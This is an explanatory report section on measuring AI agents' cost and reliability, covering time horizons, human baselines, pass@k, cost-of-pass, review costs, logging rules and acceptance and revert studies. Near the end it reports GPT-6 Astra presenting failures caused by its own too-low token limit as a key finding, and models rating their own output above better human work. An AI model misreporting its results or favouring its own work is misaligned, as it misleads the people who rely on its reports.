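Here t is the time the task takes people, h is the agent's horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability and equals one half at zero, so the chance of success is 50% when t = h. The curve is fitted to all the results, so success on a few 4-hour tasks can raise a horizon that is under 2 hours. The cap has to be high enough to pay for those long tasks, but Ord's method divides the cap by the shorter horizon. According to the reply, GPT-5's successful attempts at tasks of 1 to 2 hours had a median cost of $1.29, but the model needed a cap above $10 to reach a horizon in that range.

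The reply's main ratio has a weakness too, because it leaves out the cost of failed attempts. Suppose an agent has a 2-hour horizon under a $20 cap, and its successful attempts at 2-hour tasks cost $2. Ord's method gives $10 an hour and the reply's gives $1. Half the attempts fail at the horizon, so if every failure uses the full $20, one success and one failure cost $22 together, or $11 per hour of useful work, slightly more than Ord's figure. If failures stop at $4, the cost is $3 an hour. The cost per hour of useful work therefore depends heavily on how long failing attempts run.

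The reply checked this by including failed attempts. The median ratio rose for OpenAI's older reasoning models, which spent heavily on them, and stayed about the same for most others. There was still no upward trend. But a median can hide a few very expensive failures, which a buyer also has to pay for.

The reply's test with spending caps largely avoids this problem. It counts an attempt as a success only if it cost less than a set fraction of the human price, then finds the horizon, which is the length of the longest tasks on which at least half the attempts would succeed. Since 2024, the horizon has doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, whether the cap was 1/4 of the human price, 1/32 of it, or there was no cap. If half the attempts succeed and a buyer stops each one at the 1/32 cap, a success takes two attempts on average. It therefore costs at most 1/16 of the human price, or about 6%, including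 the failed attempts.

This evidence supports the reply's view of the trend. Results from cheap attempts improved about as fast as results with no spending limit, so rising spending cannot explain most of the growth in METR's horizons. Ord is still right that the last stretch of a model's horizon can be very expensive, and that a horizon without a price is incomplete. The reply relies on estimated costs because METR's data gave only total token counts for most attempts. Neither calculation includes the time people spend on briefing and review.

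The figures for single models are also imprecise, as METR (2026) stresses in a post on the measure's limits. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Dividing a $20 budget by that horizon could give anywhere from about $1 to $11 an hour.

### METR's expenditure horizon

Cunningham (2026) suggests in *Expenditure on Agents* that one reason agents often look cheap is that, broadly, an agent either does a task for less than a person would charge or cannot do it at all. Few tasks fall in between, so extra spending on an agent stops improving results sooner than extra spending on people.

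METR's expenditure horizon is the budget at which the two curves meet. In the invented table, Agent B and the person both complete 70% of the tasks at $64, so Agent B's expenditure horizon is $64. The agent completes more tasks than the person on smaller budgets and fewer on larger ones.

METR tried the method in 2026 on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality in the shortest time on fixed hardware. Contestants had already cut the time from about 45 minutes to under 2 minutes.

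1. METR estimated the human cost of progress. Two leading contestants recalled about 140 hours of work on six improvements, which together saved 9.8%. Combined with an AI model's estimates for the other entries, this suggested about 16 hours of work per 1% improvement. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.
2. It let six models work alone from a record set in March 2026, with up to $10,000 each for tokens and processors.
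3. It reran the agents' claimed improvements more than 40 times, because training times vary by chance and a lucky run can look like progress. All the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared.
4. It compared the remaining gains with the human line. Claude Opus 4.8 met the line at $3,300 and GPT-5.5 at $2,300. At $2,500 per 1%, these amounts correspond to improvements of about 1.3% and 0.9%.

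The agents achieved about as much as one or two human contributions, which were a small part of the estimated $250,000 of labour that went into the contest.

The result depends strongly on the first step. METR repeated the calculation with other prices for human progress:

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Claude Opus 4.8's horizon | GPT-5.5's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
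| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold change in the human cost changes Claude Opus 4.8's horizon 120-fold, and at the lowest human cost GPT-5.5 ranks higher. The horizon is therefore a rough guide at best until someone measures the human cost well.

Another difference is that the agents' budgets include processors, which made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, while the human figure covers only labour. This matters little here, because the two contestants each spent $3,000 to $4,000 on processors and set 25 records between them. That is at most $320 per record, compared with about $3,600 of labour for each record they discussed. A bigger omission from the human figure is the time they spent thinking about or discussing ideas, along with the work of researchers whose methods they borrowed. Including these would make human progress more expensive and the agents' horizons longer.

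Other limits could make the agents look better or worse than they are. The contest's maintainer judged that about 70% of the agents' ideas were fit to merge, but those ideas accounted for only about 60% of Claude Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. On the other hand, METR thinks its own setup wasted money on experiments, and the starting record already contained some AI-written improvements, which left less for the agents to find. The method also doesn't measure how people perform with an agent's help. If an agent beats people at every budget, the curves never cross and the expenditure horizon has no finite value.

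### Biases in the human baseline

Every comparison with a person depends on which person the tester chose. Kwa and colleagues gave real issues from METR's software to outside contractors and compared their times with those of the software's maintainers. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. On one issue, a maintainer needed 5 minutes and a contractor 81. At $120 an hour, the maintainer's time costs $10 and the contractor's $162, so an agent that fixes the issue for $20 costs twice as much as the maintainer but about an eighth as much as the contractor.

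The comparison covered only a few issues, but it is relevant to all of METR's horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a 2-hour task as one that would take a new employee or freelancer 2 hours, and says its estimates are probably too long for somebody who knows the project. A cost account should use the time of whoever would otherwise do the work, whether that is one of the firm's own engineers who knows the code or a freelancer.

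Dropping people who failed has the opposite effect. In one large group of tasks, Kwa and colleagues removed failures and attempts with other problems, keeping 286 successful attempts out of about 460. They had good reason to leave out failures, since the pay scheme encouraged people to give up early and move on to easier tasks. But they acknowledge that this makes tasks look shorter, especially long ones that fewer than half of people completed, and so understates the agents' horizons.

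Leaving out the time spent on failed attempts makes human work look too cheap in a cost comparison. Suppose two people complete a task in 2 and 3 hours, and a third gives up after 8. The two successful attempts average 2.5 hours, but the employer pays for 13 hours and gets two results, or 6.5 hours per result.

METR averages the time attempts take using the geometric mean, which gives less weight to very slow attempts and better predicts agents' success. The ordinary mean would be about 25% higher, according to METR's post on limits. The ordinary mean is the right one for a budget, because multiplying it by the number of tasks gives the total hours an employer pays for.

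Poorly motivated people also make a weak baseline. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* is a post that compares agents directly with METR's human results. According to a comment on it, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon by the post's measure would be only 35.9 minutes if better-motivated people did about twice as well on METR's longest tasks. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, evaluators should report how much time people had, what resources they could use and how they were motivated.

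*TasteVal* (2026), a test of research judgement, used a stronger baseline. It recruited 24 researchers with experience in the relevant fields and paid each to study the field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. At least two people attempted each task, with the same limits on computing and time, and the best attempt became the baseline. The cost of such a baseline is easy to understate because it includes preparation and the losing attempts. If two experts each prepare for 10 hours and work for 8, the baseline takes 36 paid hours, although the winning attempt lasted only 8.

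## Counting every attempt, including retries and discarded runs

An agent's result can change from run to run even if the task, model and settings stay the same, so a tester who tries often enough will sometimes get a success from an unreliable agent. Failed attempts are easy to leave out of the results, but readers need to know how many attempts the tester made and how much was spent on all of them to judge the agent's reliability and cost.

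### How attempts disappear

Some retries happen inside a single attempt. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, re-sent a request to the model up to five times if the server returned a temporary error. McFadyen and colleagues let an agent submit up to 999 answers in one attempt. A results table shows one attempt in both cases, so readers can't tell from it whether an agent had one chance to answer or hundreds. The provider's bill normally includes these retries, but a cost estimate based on the finished conversation can miss them.

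Best-of-k selection means making k complete attempts, each from a clean start, and keeping the best. If three attempts cost $2 each and only the third works, the solution cost $6, but a report that describes only the winning attempt will show $2. AI agent papers often make this hard to check. According to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), many report only a single-attempt success rate, too often from one run, and too rarely give the number of runs.

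A tester may also discard a run as invalid and start again, for example because a test machine crashed. McFadyen and colleagues discarded and reran every attempt in which a single call to the model took more than 90 minutes. Rerunning them prevents a slow server from lowering an agent's score. But if long calls are more common on hard tasks, it also removes some attempts that would probably have failed, and a customer would have to pay for those.

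### At least one success, or all of them

Researchers use two measures for repeated attempts. pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If every attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, then:

> pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k
>
> pass^k = p^k

An agent that succeeds 60% of the time has a pass@3 of 1 − 0.4³ = 93.6% and a pass^3 of 0.6³ = 21.6%. The higher figure is relevant to a user who needs one good result and can recognise it, and the lower one to a user who wants to rely on the agent every time.

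Both formulas fail if some tasks are harder than others. Suppose the agent has a 90% chance on half the tasks and a 30% chance on the rest. Its average is still 60%, but pass@3 falls to 82.8% and pass^3 rises to 37.8%. If it always succeeds on 60% of the tasks and never on the others, retrying makes no difference and both measures equal 60%.

Attempts may also depend on each other. A server outage can make several fail together, and an agent that receives notes on its last failure may do better next time. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) cautions that pass^k often differs from p^k because runs are linked.

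Li, Ko and colleagues gave each model 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or processing a refund. The last two columns below are calculated from their counts of the tasks each model never passed and the tasks it always passed.

| Model | Average success per attempt | Passed at least once in 20 | Passed all 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% |
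| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 45.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 13.4% |

If all tasks were equally hard and attempts were independent, Claude Opus 5 would have passed almost every task at least once in 20 attempts, but only 0.03% of tasks on every attempt. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 do about equally well on a single attempt but suit different users. Kimi-K3 can solve more tasks than GPT-6 Astra if somebody checks the results and lets it retry. GPT-6 Astra is more dependable. Of the tasks each model passed at least once, GPT-6 Astra passed 64% every time, compared with 14% for Kimi-K3.

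The paper's own pass^20 figures are higher for some models because its estimate gives partial credit. A task that a model passed 19 times out of 20 counts as (19/20)^20, or 36% of a success.

Coding agents are inconsistent too. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), many pass@3 scores were two to three times the corresponding pass^3 scores. But on one group of tasks in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, GPT-6 Astra's pass@3 equalled its pass^3. Its three attempts at each task therefore either all succeeded or all failed, so retries would have added cost without improving its score.

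To estimate these measures, a tester should make more than k attempts. With N attempts at a task and C successes, the usual estimate of pass@k is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain at least one success:

> Estimated pass@k = 1 − (number of groups of k from the N − C failures) ÷ (number of groups of k from all N attempts)

Ten attempts form 120 groups of three. If six attempts succeeded, four of those groups contain no success, so the estimated pass@3 is 96.7%. Twenty groups contain only successes, so the estimated pass^3 is 16.7%. An estimate from a single task is rough, so testers average over many tasks. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) adds that observing no successes doesn't prove that an agent can't do a task. An agent with a 5% chance of success would fail 20 times in a row about 36% of the time.

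### Cost-of-pass

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, combined success and price in one figure, the expected cost of getting one correct result. Suppose each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, and the user keeps trying until one works. Let n be the expected number of attempts. The user always makes one attempt and, with probability 1 − p, is then back at the start, so n = 1 + (1 − p) × n. Solving this gives n = 1/p, and therefore:

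> Cost-of-pass = c ÷ p

At $2 per attempt and a 30% chance of success, a correct result takes 3.33 attempts on average and costs $6.67. If the agent can never succeed, the cost is infinite.

Failures and successes may have different prices. Li, Gunawardena and Li (2026), in *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation*, therefore use separate costs:

> Cost per solved task = cost of a success + ((1 − p) ÷ p) × cost of a failure

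With $1.00 per success, $2.20 per failure and p = 0.8, this gives the $1.55 from the first section's example. In their own tests, a failed run used on average 0.94 to 2.9 times as much energy as a successful one. Failures used a lot of energy partly because many ran until they reached the token cap.

An average success rate can hide very expensive tasks. Take two tasks at $1 per attempt, one with a 90% chance of success and one with a 10% chance. Dividing $1 by the average rate of 50% gives $2 per success, but retrying each task until it succeeds has an expected cost of $1.11 for the first and $10 for the second, an average of $5.56. Erol and colleagues avoid this error by calculating the cost of each problem separately and then averaging.

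Most services stop after a few failures, but the same problem affects them. *The Retry Tax* gives an example with equal numbers of these easy and hard tasks. After one failed attempt, 90% of the remaining tasks are hard. Allowing a second attempt raises the completion rate from 50% to 59% and the cost per completed task from $2.00 to $2.54. If every task instead had a 50% chance of success on each attempt, the second attempt would raise the completion rate to 75% and leave the cost per completed task at $2.00.

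An agent can also have a low cost per solved task because it solves only easy tasks. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), which tests agents on long command-line jobs, the cost per solved task ranged from $19 for Hunyuan hy4 to $838 for GPT-6 Astra, which had the highest pass rate. The $19 figure is of little use to a buyer whose tasks only GPT-6 Astra can do.

### Adding the cost of checking

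Cost-of-pass treats the check that ends the retries as free. Without an automatic check, somebody has to review every attempt to find out whether it worked. If a review costs r, each attempt costs c + r:

> Cost per correct result with review = (c + r) ÷ p

With c = $2, r = $25 and p = 0.3, a correct result costs $90, compared with $6.67 if we leave out review. The $90 figure assumes that the reviewer is always right and takes as long to reject a result as to approve one.

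Including review costs can change which agent is cheaper. Suppose a second agent costs $6 per attempt and succeeds half the time. Without review, it costs $12 per correct result, so the $2 agent looks better at $6.67. If each attempt also needs a $25 review, the cost per correct result rises to $62 for the second agent and $90 for the $2 agent.

Erol and colleagues leave the cost of checking answers out of their main results, though they explain how to add it to the cost of each attempt. They also show that the basic formula can give misleading results. They told a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to answer the multiple-choice science questions in GPQA-Diamond at random. By their measure, a correct answer cost about 0.02 cents, compared with $8.07 for the cheapest real option, which combined OpenAI's o1 with a human expert. A random guess among four choices is right 25% of the time, so if an expert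 charged $25 to check each guess, a correct answer would cost $100.

Recorded runs in *The Retry Tax* show the effect on a coding agent, the OpenHands scaffold with GPT-5, on the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The benchmark's grader determined when to stop retrying, at no charge. The last column adds an assumed $25 review cost to every attempt.

| Attempts allowed | Tasks completed | Average cost per completed task | Cost per task added by the last attempt | The same, with review |
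|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.7% | $0.70 | $0.70 | $43 |
| 2 | 66.1% | $0.92 | $3.02 | $160 |
| 3 | 68.5% | $1.13 | $6.96 | $365 |
| 4 | 70.0% | $1.32 | $10.14 | $535 |

The fourth attempt completes another 1.5% of the tasks, but a reviewer would have to look at the 31.5% that remain unsolved after three attempts. A fourth attempt is worthwhile only if each added completion is worth more than the figure in the relevant column. The average cost per completion doesn't show this, because it combines the late completions with the cheaper early ones.

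The increase varies by benchmark. In 12 other coding configurations, four attempts without review typically raised the cost per completion by about 77%. On the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench, they raised it by only 24%.

### Choosing a result without a trusted checker

Human review is expensive, so companies often want a program or another model to pick the best attempt. The result then depends on whether any attempt is correct and whether the checker picks it. Iyengar (2026) measured both in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, using public records with up to 10,000 attempts per task.

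One of the models, the older Llama-3-8B-Instruct, solved competition mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would solve 96% of them, but the model solved only 61%, because it almost never solved 44 of the 128. With many more attempts, it produced at least one correct answer to 98% of all 128 problems. Choosing the most common answer was right on only about 43%, because voting can't find a correct answer when the model usually makes the same mistake.

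AI judges can also make the same mistakes as each other. On another set of mathematics problems, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were marked correct by at least six of eight judges. Making nine judge calls instead of one changed the success rate on those problems by at most 0.3 points, but added 1.2 to 4.8 points on GPQA. Extra judging is therefore worth testing on a small sample before a company pays for it on every task.

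Failed attempts may not look like failures. Li, Ko and colleagues examined 79,853 failed attempts at their business tasks. In 67% of them, the agent changed the records at least once, its last tool call returned no error, and it ended the conversation normally. A service that retries only after a visible error would have accepted all of these attempts.

A checker's mistakes also limit what more attempts can achieve. If it accepts a share a of correct results and a share f of wrong ones, then for tasks with success probability p:

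> Share of accepted results that are correct = a × p ÷ (a × p + f × (1 − p))

Suppose the checker accepts every correct result and 10% of wrong ones. No matter how many attempts the service makes, 81% of accepted results are correct when p = 0.3, but only 34% when p = 0.05. Hard tasks make up more of the remaining pool after each round, so later acceptances tend to be less likely to be correct.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found this pattern when the checker was a set of unit tests, which are small automatic checks of a program's behaviour. If accepting faulty code does enough harm compared with the value of a correct solution, the best number of attempts is zero.

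A fixed set of tests can become less reliable as models improve. On HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short programming problems, Iyengar found that the share of wrong solutions that passed the original tests rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. A checker can also be too strict. On SWE-bench Verified, filtering single attempts with an AI checker lowered the share of solved tasks from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the checker rejected correct patches and the agent had no second try.

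Even accurate selection may not justify the cost of the extra attempts. Erol and colleagues tested majority voting over three and four answers on six datasets, using models from 2024, and found that it did not reduce the cost of a correct answer on any dataset.

### Where retries make sense

Retrying can be a sensible strategy if checking is cheap. Kapoor and colleagues demonstrated this in 2024 in *AI Agents That Matter*. They compared three elaborate coding agents on HumanEval with three simple strategies, all of which used the example tests supplied with each problem:

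- Retry ran the same model up to five times, until its code passed the tests.
- Warming did the same but gradually raised the temperature, a setting that makes the model's output more random.
- Escalation started with a cheap model and switched to more expensive ones after failures.

Warming was about as accurate as the best of the three elaborate agents. Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more than warming, and LATS cost over 50 times more. Many researchers had credited planning and self-criticism for the agents' high scores, but nobody had properly tested whether plain retries would do as well.

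The models in that experiment, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are long out of date, and solutions to HumanEval problems are easy to check. The paper acknowledged that elaborate methods might help more on harder tasks, such as those in SWE-bench. Its comparison is still useful, because a new agent should beat simple retries that cost the same.

A user with a good checker, however, needs only one success. If tests reject every failure for a few cents, r is almost zero and the cost returns to c/p. Then pass@k is a fair score if the report includes the cost of every attempt. But *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) notes that unit tests are less thorough than proof checkers.

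The case for retrying is clearest when a machine checks the proofs. If an agent proves a theorem in 1% of its attempts and each attempt costs $2, a proof costs $200 on average, and nobody has to read the failed attempts. A mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem, but only once.

One-off checking costs of this kind don't grow with the number of attempts:

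> Cost per correct result with a reusable check = one-off cost + c ÷ p

If writing good tests for a bug costs $25 and running them costs almost nothing, a correct repair from the 30% agent costs $25 + $6.67 = $31.67, compared with $90 if a person reviews every attempt. But the tests have to exist before they can be used to separate correct repairs from incorrect ones, so a company with a new bug may not be able to match a benchmark's pass@k.

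### A rule for failed, timed-out and invalid runs

Testers disagree about which runs count. *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (2026) treats a timeout as a failure. Li, Ko and colleagues also count system errors as failures, while McFadyen and colleagues reran attempts with timed-out calls.

Which attempts are counted can change the results considerably. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts, of which 60 succeed, 30 fail and 10 time out. The timeouts cost $6 each and the others $2. Counting every attempt gives a 60% success rate and a cost of $4 per success. Dropping the timeouts gives 67% and $3, which overstates the agent's performance. Treating every test machine crash as the agent's failure would understate what the agent can do.

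Li, Gunawardena and Li record each run as passed, failed, timed out, lacking a final answer, or invalid. A run is invalid if a fault in the equipment or the test stopped it, and they repeat an invalid run at most three times. They fix the rules before testing begins.

One of their rules favours the agent, however. If a disturbance could only make a task harder, such as a slow queue for shared software, a success remains valid but a failure does not. Suppose a slow queue occurs in 20% of runs but doesn't change the agent's success rate of 60%. Repeating only the failures among those runs once would raise its score to 64.8%. A neutral rule repeats either all the affected runs or none.

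A practical logging rule has five steps:

1. Create an entry when each attempt starts, before anybody knows the result. Record the task, the attempt number and the version of the model and scaffold.
2. Record retries inside the attempt, including resent requests and repeated submissions, and state the limits on them.
3. Define invalid runs before the test. Limit them to faults outside the agent, and have somebody who can't see the result apply the definition.
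4. Close every entry with one of the outcomes below, and never delete it. If a run is repeated, link the new entry to the old one.
5. Record the cost of each attempt separately. Costs can vary widely between runs of the same task, which *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) identifies as a problem for budgeting.

| Outcome | Success rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Success | Include |
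| Fail | Failure | Include |
| Timeout or budget cap | Failure | Include |
| No final answer | Failure | Include |
| Invalid because of a fault in the test | Leave out, and report the number | Show separately |
| Service outage in everyday use | Failure, unless a retry succeeds | Include, with the cost of any retry |

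## Counting only results that are accepted and last

In the logging rule above, a pass means only that the grader found no fault. The full-cost formula divides by the number of lasting results, so a tester also has to check whether people accept the work and whether it lasts.

### A procedure for agents and people

1. Name a reviewer who would have to live with the result, such as the maintainer of a program or the client who ordered a design. Define acceptance before the reviewer sees any work.
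2. Collect human work on the same tasks and mix it with the agent's. Hide who produced each piece.
3. Ask the reviewer to accept or decline each piece, and to give the main reason for declining.
4. Calculate one acceptance rate for the agent and another for people.
5. Follow all accepted work for the same number of days. Leave out any piece that the reviewer accepted too late to complete the period.
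6. Search for reversals and corrections in the same way for both groups, and check a sample by hand. A later change to the same file may have nothing to do with the original work.

The human work serves as a control because reviewers have tastes and make mistakes, so they decline some competent work whoever wrote it. If a reviewer accepts 50% of an agent's work and 70% of people's, the agent is 20 percentage points behind. Hiding the source matters because a reviewer who knows that software wrote a patch may judge it more harshly or more trustingly.

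### Patches that pass the tests but fail review

In March 2026, METR published a study that applied the first four steps to SWE-bench Verified. Four active maintainers reviewed 296 pull requests from agents and 47 from people. Two work on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. Their projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The agents used five models, the newest being GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The human pull requests were the original fixes, which the projects had already merged. The maintainers knew that some of the work came from people, but METR did not tell them which.

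The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes. They rated the average human fix as 90% of the way to being mergeable, so many of their objections probably concerned details. METR used the 68% to measure reviewer noise and divided the agents' acceptance rates by it, so an agent with a raw rate of 34% has an adjusted rate of 50%. The test scores needed no adjustment because every human fix passes the tests.

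On average, the agents' adjusted acceptance rate was 24.2 points below their test score. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. The averages behind these gaps follow from two equations, where s is the test score and m the raw acceptance rate:

> s − m = 34.9
>
> s − m ÷ 0.68 = 24.2

Solving them gives s = 58% and m = 23%, so out of 100 tasks, the average agent passed the tests on 58, and the maintainers would have merged its patch on 23. Adjusting for noise raises the 23 to 33. A study without the human control would have reported the larger, unadjusted gap between passing and merging, and made the agents look worse than they were.

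Dividing by 68% assumes that the maintainers never accept a bad patch. If they accept a share a of good patches and a share f of bad ones, the correction is:

> Share of patches that are good = (observed acceptance − f) ÷ (a − f)

The maintainers accepted about 39% of the patches that passed the tests. If a = 68%, about 58% of those patches were good when f = 0, and 51% when f = 10%. METR's summary is that maintainers would decline roughly half of the patches that pass.

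The size of the gap is uncertain by several points, even though it is reported with decimals. The 68% comes from only 47 pull requests, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 54% to 80%. Across that range, the adjusted gap would be about 16 to 29 points. METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. The gap also varied between projects, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so the study can't show whether any strictness there came from the project's standards or the reviewer's own.

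#### Why the maintainers declined

Each rejection came with a main reason. Some patches did not fix the reported problem or had bugs of their own. Some fixed it but broke something else in the project. Others worked but were too long or ignored the project's conventions. These faults take very different amounts of work to fix. A maintainer can tidy up a clumsy patch, but one that misses the bug may need a fresh attempt.

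The reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude Opus 4 received barely more approvals than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many patches that would have failed the tests with the earlier model now failed only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than Anthropic's models.

Maintainers' style preferences do not explain the whole gap. METR repeated the analysis with a lower bar, counting a patch as successful if it passed the tests and a maintainer judged it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human fixes met that standard, but the agents' adjusted scores were still about half their test scores.

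#### One submission and no feedback

Each agent submitted one patch and never saw the maintainers' comments. A human contributor usually reads the comments and revises, and the 47 human fixes were finished versions. METR therefore does not claim that agents cannot pass review, and it expects that better prompting could solve many of the quality problems.

Feedback could greatly increase the number of acceptable patches. If the average agent received one round of comments on its 35 declined patches and fixed half of them, about 40 of its 100 patches would be acceptable instead of 23, but this would require 35 more attempts and 35 more reviews. A tester who has the money should report acceptance both at first submission and after one round of comments, because a company that hands out work overnight depends on the first figure, while a developer who works alongside the agent depends more on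 the second.

Some of METR's other choices favoured the agents. METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which a project would normally require, and removed stray debugging files from the patches. Counting every patch that failed the automatic tests as unacceptable slightly disadvantaged the agents. In a small check of such patches, maintainers found valid work on 1 of 27 tasks. The maintainers also had to judge without the project's usual automatic checks, which may have made them warier of everyone's work.

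The stricter standard shortens time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 50% horizon on these tasks fell from about 50 minutes to about 8 when solutions were judged by the maintainers' decisions instead of the tests. Few SWE-bench tasks are very short or very long, so METR had to extrapolate and is more confident in the direction of this difference than in its size.

It is unclear whether newer models have narrowed the gap. Across the five models, acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference is barely distinguishable from noise when METR includes only the models that led the field at their release. The newest model in the study dates from 2025. Claude Opus 5 has since scored 97% on the tests, so only review results still have much room to improve.

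### Freelance projects and research work

Most work outside programming has no test suite, so people have to judge it from the start. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) built the Remote Labor Index from real freelance projects in many fields. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, it contains 240 projects worth $144,000 in total, or $600 each on average. Human judges compare the agent's work on each project with what a paid professional delivered, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which they rate the agent's work at least as good. *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* (Jones, 2025) describes the standard as work that a reasonable client would accept.

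| Date | Leading agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The July figure comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which notes that the newer models also had stronger scaffolds. The November figure comes from Anthropic's announcement of Claude Fable 5.2, which the company ran at high effort. The same announcement reports about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so a client's chance of getting acceptable work depended heavily on which model did it.

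Even a good professional probably couldn't reach an automation rate of 100%. Suppose a second, equally skilled freelancer did all 240 projects. If the judges never called a tie, the second freelancer would win about half of the comparisons and score about 50%. Ties count in the newcomer's favour, so the real score would be higher, but some good work would still lose. Without a second freelancer's score as a control, nobody can tell how far 41.3% is from human performance.

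The choice of projects has the opposite effect. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that tasks in the index are well defined and relatively self-contained. A freelancer's client has already decided what to order and written it down. Employees often have to work out what is needed themselves, and an agent that does well with a finished brief may do worse without one.

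Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested agents on this messier kind of work by giving them tasks from its own operations. The first round, in October 2026, covered six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch graded the results against lists of requirements that its employees have to meet. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Yet Epoch would have rejected or sent back every task if an employee had submitted it.

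*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes the November round, which included newer models. GPT-6.2 Astra met 65% of the requirements and Claude Fable 5.2 met 82%, but again none of the six models reached the employee standard on any task. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre, so whether an output counts as accepted can depend on whose standard is used.

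An agent can meet a high share of the requirements and still have no results accepted, because one serious fault is enough to spoil a piece of work. If a task had ten independent requirements and an agent had an 82% chance of meeting each one, it would meet all ten only 14% of the time. The requirements it misses may also be the hard ones. In the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with a token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. Most of the work may have been sound, but a reader who trusted the finding would have drawn a false conclusion.

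Epoch's result may understate how much of the organisation's work agents can do. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. A test that drops tasks once agents can do them will keep showing low acceptance, however much of the work agents take over. Employees' first drafts may need revision too, so a fair comparison would also count how many of those pass unchanged.

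In the November test, Hong also found that the models preferred their own output to better human work. A company that saves money on human reviewers by letting a model approve its own results is therefore likely to record too many acceptances, unless it regularly compares the model's decisions with a person's.

### What happens to code after a merge

None of these tests follows the work after the decision. Two studies from September 2026 do so for real software projects, both using pull requests from the public AIDev collection. The pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025 and come from five coding agents: OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code.

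Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, looked for reverts, commits (saved code changes) that undo earlier ones. For each merged pull request, Kraishan took the file it had changed most and searched the next 90 days of commits to that file for messages that looked like reverts. The table adds two figures to Kraishan's revert rates. The first is the share of sampled pull requests that were merged. The second, in the last column, multiplies that by the share of merged pull requests that were not reverted.

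| Author | Merged | Reverted within 90 days of merging | Merged and not reverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 83% | 6.1% | 78% |
| Cursor | 65% | 11.4% | 58% |
| Claude Code | 59% | 10.5% | 53% |
| Devin | 54% | 14.5% | 46% |
| GitHub Copilot | 43% | 12.5% | 38% |
| People | 76% | 11.5% | 68% |

For each of the five agents, projects declined far more pull requests than they later reverted. Copilot needed an average of 2.7 pull requests to produce one lasting change, compared with 1.5 for people and 1.3 for Codex. Only two agents had revert rates that clearly differed from the human rate. Codex's was lower and Devin's was higher.

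An average over all agents would hide this. The agents' combined revert rate is 7.7%, well below the human rate of 11.5%, but Codex accounts for three quarters of the agents' merges. Without Codex, the agents' combined rate is 13.0%.

In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) looked for repairs instead. They searched for later pull requests that the dataset labels as fixes, that the project merged within 30 days, and that changed at least one of the same files. They ignored files that change all the time, such as lists of software versions. A shared file is weak evidence of a repair, so two of the researchers examined a sample of 50 pairs, and an AI judge then examined the rest, to decide whether each later pull request repaired something the earlier one had introduced. A researcher checked 30 of the judge's positive verdicts on agents' work and 30 on people's,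 and found that 27 in each group were right.

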